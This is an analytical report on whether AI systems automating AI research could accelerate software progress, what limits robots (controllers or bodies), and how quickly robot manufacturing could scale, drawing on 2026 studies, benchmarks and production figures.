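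AI researchers could also turn to work that needs less computing, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. Eth and Davidson even suggest that the field could abandon machine learning and design intelligent programs by reasoning alone. For decades, however, methods that use large amounts of computing have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human insight. Eth and Davidson point out that computing power grew much faster than the supply of researchers in those decades. With a thousand times more researchers and the same chips, methods that rely on insight might become more competitive.

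Even excellent algorithms might be useless without more chips. Work by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues find convincing, suggests that algorithmic efficiency has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In the most extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, improving efficiency from 50 to 100 would double capability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing until the company had more chips.

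A less worrying explanation for the pattern might be that companies looked for methods that worked well at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If their number of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that worked at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many such methods there are.

Training also takes time. If each new generation of models needs a training run of several months, AI researchers could not use all their discoveries within days. A company could use its efficiency gains to shorten the run, but could not then use the same gains to improve the model. Some improvements, including better tools and code that runs existing models faster, need no new run. Forethought therefore expects training time to slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

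With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* to between about 0.5 and 2, a range whose geometric midpoint is 1. Their estimate is therefore consistent with either a software explosion or the lack of one, even though they are among the researchers who have argued most carefully for an explosion. That uncertainty seems about right, given how little evidence there is on how experiments and researchers combine.

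### Faster progress in some parts of research

Research could also speed up for a while and then stall, because AI systems are better at some parts of it than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI systems make the first a thousand times cheaper but cannot improve the second. Training costs would fall by almost half, and further work on the first process would then save almost nothing.

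Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. AI agents do best at speeding up code, but nobody could repeat Claude's 52-fold speed-up many times on the same test program.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The agents of 2026 were contributing to research by making the easier advances, which correspond to the low-hanging apples. If agents never improved, they would provide a one-off gain and leave the harder problems to people, like a robot that never grows taller. A better model would solve some of those harder problems, so the size of the gain from each new model matters more than the first gain.

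METR has tried to measure how much human work it takes to speed up AI training, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model that each 1 percent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. At that rate, doubling the speed would take around 1,100 hours. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

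METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a version that people had already improved many times, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. The AI models made only small contributions. This is a fair test of whether agents can build on experts' progress, and it is harder than speeding up an inefficient program. But the contest covers one small model, so it provides little evidence about whether agents could find better ways to collect data or design a new kind of model.

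Better data might be the harder problem. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies filter the text they train on and build practice tasks that let a model learn by trial and error. Filtering may be close to a one-time gain. Practice tasks could be easier to multiply, especially if AI systems learn to design good ones.

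The feedback loop could run at full speed and still have little effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that people would pay for elsewhere. A company could build AI systems that excel at optimizing training code, and their successors could be even better at it but no better at running a warehouse. In practice the skills overlap, and a system that is good at optimizing might discover how to make models learn from much less data, which would help with almost everything. The distinction matters for robots because a system that is very good at improving its own benchmark scores may still be unable to do physical work such as fitting a pipe.

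### What the first measurements suggest

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiplied three numbers: the returns to research, *r*; how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable; and how much more capable the systems become when software gets more efficient. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra inputs.

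The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The past relationship between this score and training compute implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, so those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort to keep progress from slowing. The paper puts the threshold at 15 percent more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

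They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 works out at about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. At this rate, and with no growth in other inputs, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

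The calculation is mostly useful for showing which numbers matter, and small changes to them can reverse the answer. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent figure would then be above the threshold, and the loop would already be sustaining itself.

But 9 percent is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimates. METR's survey of technical workers in 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point. People are also only one input to research. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share reflects how much researchers contribute, making them four times as productive would raise total research effort by about 1.6 times. That is 3 percent per point,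 too little to reach even the lower threshold.

Anthropic's staff later reported a 12-fold gain with their best internal model. Spread over 16 points, that gain would just about reach the original threshold. But the model was probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the gain per point.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the gain, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point for this measure. Even at 0.3, if *r* is 1, AI researchers would need to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15 percent threshold. No company has published its share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing used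 to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the fraction cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it could still have been small in July.

The loop seems to be getting stronger. GPT-2 was not much more useful to researchers than GPT-1, but GPT-5 was far more useful to them than GPT-4. An average over 16 points can obscure this change. Suppose AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and 4 times as productive after all 16. The gain would average 9 percent per point overall, but 13 percent per point over the last eight. Whether progress accelerates next depends on the recent gain, which nobody has measured well.

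In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calculation a loose first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable given the numbers, but it should be tentative.

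### Has progress already accelerated?

METR's time horizons are doubling faster than before, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled. Both results suggest that progress has sped up, but neither shows that the loop sustains itself. A company could double its pace because AI saves its staff time, then continue at the new pace indefinitely. The loop would sustain an acceleration only if the faster progress produced models that sped up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

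Other inputs have also been growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the number of staff at leading companies has doubled or tripled annually. New training methods can also speed up progress for a few years. To isolate AI's effect on its own progress, one would need to know how fast models would have improved with the same chips, the same staff and no help from AI.

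*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that very fast progress might not come from AI improving itself, and that self-improvement might pass the threshold for acceleration before anyone saw progress speed up. The paper uses a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each infected person infects. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If the number is only slightly above 1 and a cycle takes months, the acceleration would be hard to see at first. The number also has no fixed relationship to how capable the models are. Two companies with equally good models could be on opposite sides of the threshold, for example because one uses its discoveries in new models much sooner.

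Forecasters have considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the models of 2026 were doing most of the coding at Anthropic, so their estimates may be out of date.

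### Better chips and more chips

The discussion so far has assumed that chips stay fixed. This makes the software loop easier to study, but no one expects them to. AI systems could also design better chips, and the money they earn could pay for more chips. A software loop that would die out on its own might continue with these additions.

Returns to research on hardware have been high. In earlier work, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research had halved the cost of computing about seven times. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. These figures are probably too high, as Forethought acknowledges, because they attribute to research some savings that came from practice and larger factories. Much of the research money also went on experiments, which AI researchers could not replace with more thinking.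 Even so, only a large correction would bring *r* for hardware below 1.

In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the conditions under which a network of such loops would accelerate. They consider everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data, and ask how much a 1 percent rise in each one increases the rate at which people or machines add to it and to the others. Suppose a 1 percent rise in software quality increases the rate of software improvement by 0.6 percent and the rate of chip improvement by 0.5 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in chip quality increases the rate of chip improvement by 0.6 percent and the rate of software improvement by 0.5 percent. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both rise by 1 percent, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, which is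 more than 1, so growth speeds up.

In general, these effects form a matrix with one row and one column for each thing that accumulates. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the network amplifies a rise in all its parts, once they are rising in the proportions the network itself produces. In the example it is 1.1. Growth can therefore accelerate without research being explosive in any one field, if improvements in several fields speed up progress in the others enough.

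Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI companies. More capable models bring in more money, which companies spend on chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers, and all of these lead to more capable models. The strength of these loops adds to that of the software loop. On the 9 percent estimate, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the others would have to supply 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Counting only the chips used for training, each additional ECI point would have to increase a company's budget by about 7 percent. That does not sound high given that leading companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, but investors provide much of the money, and nobody has measured how much of it depends on each improvement in the models.

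AI's effect on the economy as a whole was still very small in 2026. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The money loop was working mainly through AI companies and their investors, and investors could stop investing if the expected revenue did not arrive.

These loops are also slower than the software loop, because someone has to manufacture the chips and build data centres to hold them. The world's stock of AI computing power was doubling about every seven months in 2026, which is very fast for physical equipment. But local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of that year.

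The calculation for AI companies assumes that twice the money buys twice as many new chips. This is nearly true for a single company, which can outbid other buyers without raising the price much. If every AI company doubles its spending at once, the price of chips rises unless chip plants, power stations and data centres expand too. People still do most of that building, and AI systems could take it over only if they had machines that can do physical work.

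## Whether capable AI would lead to capable robots

A useful robot needs a controller that chooses the right movements and a body that can carry them out. Roboticists and forecasters disagree about which of these holds robots back. If it is the controller, automated AI research could make existing robots much more useful. If it is the body, someone would also have to develop better hands, joints and batteries and test them over long periods.

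### How a robot learns to move

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe such a model from the company Physical Intelligence in *π0.7*. They started with a model that could already interpret pictures and text, then attached a smaller network that produces movements.

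The combined model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". It produces the next 50 movement commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then plans again from newer images, so it can correct a movement that has started to go wrong.

Much of the training data comes from people who drive robots through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The model learns to predict what the person did next. These recordings are often inconsistent. If half the operators reach around a bottle from the left and half from the right, a model that averages the two paths will knock the bottle over. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They could then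 train on clumsy and failed attempts too, and ask the finished model for fast work without mistakes. When they left out either the labels or the recordings of robots' own earlier attempts, the model did worse on every task they compared.

Robots can also learn by trial and error. A robot attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful movements more likely. This practice is far faster in simulation than on a real robot, but simulations leave out much of the world. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, compares the resulting robots to blind gymnasts who perform a routine perfectly until they meet an unexpected kerb. Developers hope to train robots in world models, AI systems that generate an interactive video of a scene, but world models perform poorly in situations outside their training data.

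### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Robots do best at tasks close to their training. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 attempts on a set of simulated tasks. Results on real robots are much more uneven. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) gave several models 20 attempts at each of four tasks with a low-cost arm. The models moved a pen successfully in 70 to 95 percent of attempts, but none sorted objects by colour in more than 10 percent. The two papers tested different models on different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of simulation, but a near-perfect score in simulation is little guarantee of success on a real robot.

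Success rates usually fall further when the task or the surroundings change. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) covers more than 800 attempts by seven models on real robots. One of them, an imitation-learning controller called ACT, succeeded 18 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 8 percent in unfamiliar ones. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), an earlier Physical Intelligence model averaged a 24 percent success rate on benchmark tasks it had not trained on. Its successes included closing a microwave, and its failures included closing a laptop lid.

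The newer π0.7 seems to transfer its skills better. Ai and colleagues gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it clearly beat the company's two previous models. It also folded a T-shirt with a pair of arms that had never folded laundry and were longer and heavier than most of those in its training data. It did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with those arms. The company ran these tests itself, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell how new an instruction is to a model with such broad training. For some new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first had to coach the robot through each step.

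### Robots at work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an Epoch AI review, assessed robots on 14 tasks. It found that robots were already commercially viable for moving around and for picking up goods in warehouses, but that most other handling work remained in the laboratory. Mining companies, for example, run thousands of driverless haul trucks. Moving around is easier than handling objects because an error of 10 centimetres rarely matters when a robot crosses a room but makes it miss a glass it is reaching for.

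These are some of the longest or best-documented runs of robots handling objects:

| Robot and work | Length of run | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and storing warehouse goods | In regular use | Probably over 99% | Close to human |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours | 99.4% | One every 100 seconds |
| Kuavo humanoids, loading car parts | About 1,000 hours | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds a part, against 15 for a skilled worker |
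| Figure 02 humanoid, loading metal parts at BMW | Over 1,250 hours | No rate reported | One part every 50 seconds |
| Best of four open models, moving items between bins | Hundreds of attempts | About 4 minutes between human assists | 5% of human output |

The last row comes from PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), which gives results from a public leaderboard for robot controllers. PhAIL used the same arm and objects for every model, and the person supervising the robot did not know which model was controlling it. That makes it the most careful test in the table, though it dates from April and covers only open models. The other figures come mostly from companies or from interviews with people in the industry. Rivière and Denain put the napkin robot at about 60 percent of human speed, which seems high because most people can fold a napkin in less than a minute.

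The Kuavo robots work for ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that 15 of them loaded more than 60,000 parts in a year. Loading 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each takes 580 to 670 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15 robots. Each robot would then have worked less than 70 hours in the year, or about two weeks' work for a person. At 98 percent reliability and 60 parts an hour, something would go wrong about every 50 minutes.

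BMW's humanoid robot did one job for 11 months in a place the company had prepared for it. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, and that no carmaker has publicly shown that a humanoid paid for itself. Carmakers keep trying humanoids because their factories suit human bodies, and rebuilding a hall for ordinary robots often costs more than the robots themselves.

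In November, the Chinese company AGIBOT tested humanoids in a less orderly place, using six of them to staff a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), citing a trade newsletter, reports that four finished the shift, one could not stock shelves, and one could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store. Together the six completed 1,730 tasks, or between 12 and 18 per robot per hour.

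Small failure rates matter more when a job has many steps. A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without error only 67 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, its success rate for the whole job rises to 98 percent. Human workers notice and correct most mistakes, so a robot's ability to recover from errors may matter more than a lower error rate.

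### What automated research could improve

Robots have far less data to learn from than language models, which could train on text from the internet. AGIBOT runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people operate robots in a mock shop, and a San Francisco start-up called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work. More robots would help, since 10,000 of them working 20 hours a day would record nearly 23 years of experience daily. But until robots are good enough to sell in such numbers, someone has to pay for most of that experience.

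AI researchers, human or artificial, could reduce the amount of data robots need. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a change to how a robot model learns before it practises specific tasks. On long jobs with unfamiliar objects, the new model scored 82.5 percent and a model without this stage scored 47.5 percent. The researchers made only ten attempts at each task, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it came from a better method. Physical Intelligence's use of failed attempts is another example. Cotra expects automated research to cut the need for data by orders of magnitude. In *Planned Obsolescence*, she argued that the remaining work would mainly be building robots and deploying AI widely.

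Automated researchers could also write more realistic simulations, label recordings and decide which skills a robot should practise next. All of this is computer work, much of it similar to what AI agents already do at AI companies. The limits from the previous section still apply, since somebody has to check each idea on real robots, which a laboratory can't copy the way it copies software.

Touch is harder, because people have hardly begun to record it. Cameras can collect millions of hours of video, but no standard device captures what a hand feels. A group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand attached, so that the operator feels the forces on the robot's joints while sensors in the robot's fingers record contact. AI systems could help design such devices and interpret their signals, but someone would have to build the devices and use them long enough to gather the data.

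Durability tests also take a long time. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, a single test takes 231 days. A faster rig or a good theory of metal fatigue would shorten it. Running many robots at once only partly substitutes for running each one longer, because a hundred robots that each work for 50 hours will not reveal a part that wears out after 1,000 hours.

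### The case that control is the bottleneck

Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could operate a robot. This argument depends on what existing machines can do when someone competent controls them. Binder notes that industrial arms surpassed human precision and strength more than 50 years ago, but could neither see nor think. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material, built structures under water and performed surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers moved by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots may need even less dexterity, since a drill can be built into the arm instead of held in a hand.

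These examples show that simple hands can do a great deal, but the people who use them have some advantages over a robot. An amputee often has one natural hand and feels some of the force through the cable. Many manipulators for handling radioactive material also pass forces back to the operator. And all these people have decades of experience of how objects behave when pushed, twisted or dropped, which a robot controller would have to acquire in some way.

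In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models already have it. They gave ten models control of robots in 182 tasks, most of them simulated. The models could look at images and use the commands each benchmark supplied, but had no extra software to help them see or move. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8 percent of the tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 44.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41.8 percent.

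A model can understand a scene well and still be bad at acting in it. The Chinese model Qwen-Max answered 68.9 percent of spatial questions correctly, close to Astra's 69.4 percent, but completed only 9.3 percent of the robot tasks. Better robot hands would not fix most of the common failures, which included moving the gripper precisely without grasping the object, putting something on the edge of a sink instead of in the basin, and stopping before the job was done.

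The results therefore support the view that control is a bottleneck, but they show that skill at computer work doesn't automatically carry over to controlling robots. Astra could do advanced mathematics and programming but failed most of the robot tasks. Binder could reply that Astra can't yet do every remote job, so its results don't test his claim. The trend also favours him, since OpenAI's earlier Sol model completed 19.8 percent of the tasks, less than half of Astra's score. However, Huang and colleagues did not give every model the same time limits and views of the scene.

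### The case that bodies are the bottleneck

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data with the wrong hardware. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, even though she could still see and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers.

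Brooks says robot companies try to teach such skills mostly from video, or from people who operate robots with almost no sense of force. He doubts that more of this data would make up for what it leaves out. He argues that AI systems learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had already worked out how to record sound and light in a form that kept the information people need, which nobody has done for touch.

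A reader objected in the comments that people once made a similar argument about language, claiming that AI systems could not master it without experience of the things words refer to. That prediction failed, and Brooks admits that language models surprised him too. But a video of a hand doesn't record how hard it is squeezing, whereas a text contains all the words its author wrote. Some of this missing information can be inferred from the way an object bends or slips, but there may be nothing to infer it from when the hand is inside a machine, where no camera can see it.

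Robot hands wear out too quickly. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, so most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. The π0.7 robots use them too. Hindustan Times reports that the best hands of late 2026 match or exceed human dexterity, though not human sensitivity. Both claims could be true if the new hands can make the right movements but don't last, or if no controller yet makes full use of them.

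Brooks also warns that walking humanoids are dangerous when they fall, because powerful motors keep their stiff legs balanced. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so Brooks estimates that its motors put about eight times as much energy into keeping it upright. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid. Companies can keep people out of the robots' working area, as they already do with many industrial machines, or use robots on wheels, which avoid much of the danger. In an industry without people, a falling robot could still damage itself and whatever it landed on, but it wouldn't hurt anyone. Danger to people is therefore mainly an obstacle to early deployment.

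Brooks runs part of a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in scepticism about humanoids, just as humanoid companies have one in optimism. He expects today's humanoids to fail at learning human dexterity from video, and thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, but he doesn't say that machines can never be dexterous.

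Lee puts more weight on energy use, reliability and repair. In his debate with Cotra, he imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs a repair every few days. A human body works for decades, and a cut finger heals. Batteries do limit mobile robots. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, although wheeled ones last 10 to 20. Machines that stay in one place don't have this limit because they can plug in.

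Breakdowns matter more, because in a self-sufficient industry other robots would have to repair them. Suppose each repair takes ten hours of robot labour. If robots work for 200 hours between breakdowns, repairs use about 5 percent of their working time, leaving most of it for other work. If they work for only ten hours between breakdowns, repairs use all of it. Better software could reduce wear by moving joints more gently and could have parts replaced before they fail, but it could not make a weak gear last for years.

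### When poor hands are good enough

Researchers can separate the two bottlenecks by having a skilled person operate the same robot through its own cameras. If the person can do the job and the AI system cannot, the problem is the controller. If the person fails too, the problem is the body or the remote controls. In the T-shirt test, a small example of this approach, π0.7 matched experts who were new to those arms. More comparisons like this, with practised operators and industrial tasks, would settle much of the dispute.

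Lee concedes that hands may matter less than they seem to. He thinks many cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps with the world's machines redesigned to have bigger knobs. This is close to Binder's position. It also weakens Brooks's argument, which concerns robots that take over human jobs in unchanged workplaces. Brooks says that people without touch or without arms could do factory work only if the jobs were restructured. An industry that builds its own factories could design the jobs that way from the start.

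Slowness is also easier to overcome than inability. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours, and twice as many robots would do twice as much. But adding robots doesn't help with a job that none of them can do, and the hardest jobs may include maintaining robots. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the view is poor. There had been progress on easier versions of this task. One robot took 27 seconds to plug in each of four kinds of rigid connector but never failed, and the battery maker CATL claimed 99 percent reliability at human speed with connectors on flexible cables. Designers could also make repairs easier, for example by letting a robot swap a whole forearm and leave the delicate work to a specialised machine.

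Evidence from late 2026 suggests that control limits robots more than hardware does in most factory work, because robots fail at many tasks their bodies could perform. If AI research removed that limit, durability would probably become the main problem before touch did, because every moving part wears out, whereas redesign can reduce the need for sensitive fingers.

Lee still expects people to keep the last few percent of the work. Specialised machines are cheaper and tougher than humanoids, so a company may automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire someone to carry parts, clear jams and make repairs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code from the same broad training. They agree on some of the signs to watch, including the number of humanoids and the quality of their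 hands. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

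## How quickly robots could be manufactured

A robot that could do a worker's job would pay for itself quickly. Binder considers one that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would cover its price after 1,000 hours of work, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

That conclusion holds under much worse assumptions. A robot that works at a third of human speed replaces $10 of labour an hour and pays for itself in 18 weeks. If it lasts only a year, it still does work worth almost three times its price, or almost nine times at full human speed.

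These figures leave out running costs, which matter most for slow robots. In his early 2025 essay *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that the AI software might cost $10 an hour to run at first. At that cost, a robot working at full speed would need about nine weeks to pay for itself, and one working at a third of human speed never would. Todd expected the computing cost to fall about threefold a year and become negligible within six years. Repairs could also use up the savings. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. It would do about $5,000 of work between repairs, so whether anyone bought it would depend largely on the cost of each repair.

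Some humanoids already cost less than Binder's robot. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Todd put the typical price at about $100,000 in early 2025. He assumed that costs would fall by 20 percent each time production doubled, as they have for solar power, so a thousandfold increase in production would bring the price down to roughly $10,000. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had been falling by 40 percent a year, compared with the bank's earlier forecast of 15 to 20 percent.

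### Output in 2025 and 2026

In an Epoch AI study, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of five types the world makes:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
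| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the extrapolation that humanoid output will keep doubling every six months and reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. They have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers use for inspection and security.

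The same trend predicts about 64,000 humanoids for 2026, and the real number was probably a little lower. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter roughly matched the third, the year's total was around 55,000, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

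Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. Counting robots at different stages of a sale can't explain a gap this large. In 2025, for example, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold.

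A short burst of growth can be misleading, as the record of the largest maker shows. AGIBOT (2026) announced in March that it had taken nearly two years to build its first 1,000 humanoids, about another year to reach 5,000, and three months to go from 5,000 to 10,000. By September it had built 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The second 10,000 took roughly six months, so its rate of production had hardly risen since March. Counterpoint's figures imply that AGIBOT shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its average for the previous two quarters, so the growth in shipments came from other companies.

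Most of that growth came from robots that greet visitors, guide tours or serve customers. AGIBOT expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. These sales show that companies can build tens of thousands of humanoids, but they provide little evidence about whether the robots can repay their price by replacing labour.

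Manufacturers still mostly want conventional industrial equipment. Toyota estimated that it might need 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be of this kind and the company had not approved a budget, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

### How fast production grew in past emergencies

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand would jump and manufacturers could raise almost any amount of money. Denain and Rivière looked at what happened when governments suddenly wanted far more of a complicated product. They compared how much output multiplied each year before and after the shock:

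| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

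In the cases considered most comparable, the shock raised the yearly growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives fivefold yearly growth, or a doubling roughly every five months. At the low end, quadruped output would double about every eight months. Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

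To apply this to humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that growth has slowed by then to a doubling every nine months, which would put output at about 200,000 robots a year. Three years of emergency growth would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

It is unclear whether this is too optimistic. Demand for a machine that can replace most manual labour could be much larger than demand for tanks. But a wartime government can order car companies to stop making cars, and engineers already knew how to build the tanks and planes. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government spending.

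### Factories

Building new factories sets a minimum delay. Denain and Rivière think that a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Their best comparison is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so converting an existing one would be quicker. Ford converted a car plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

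Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla's last Model S and Model X cars left the line at Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and that by 21 October the company was building Optimus robots in the same space. The conversion took less than six months, though Tesla had announced it in January and so had time to prepare. Tesla did not publish an output figure.

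Reaching full output will take longer. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives Elon Musk's target as 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk also warned that Optimus has around 10,000 parts and that the weakest point in the supply chain will limit production. The hands are the hardest part to make. Tesla does not expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027, and it plans to use the first 10,000 to 20,000 to practise tasks and gather training data.

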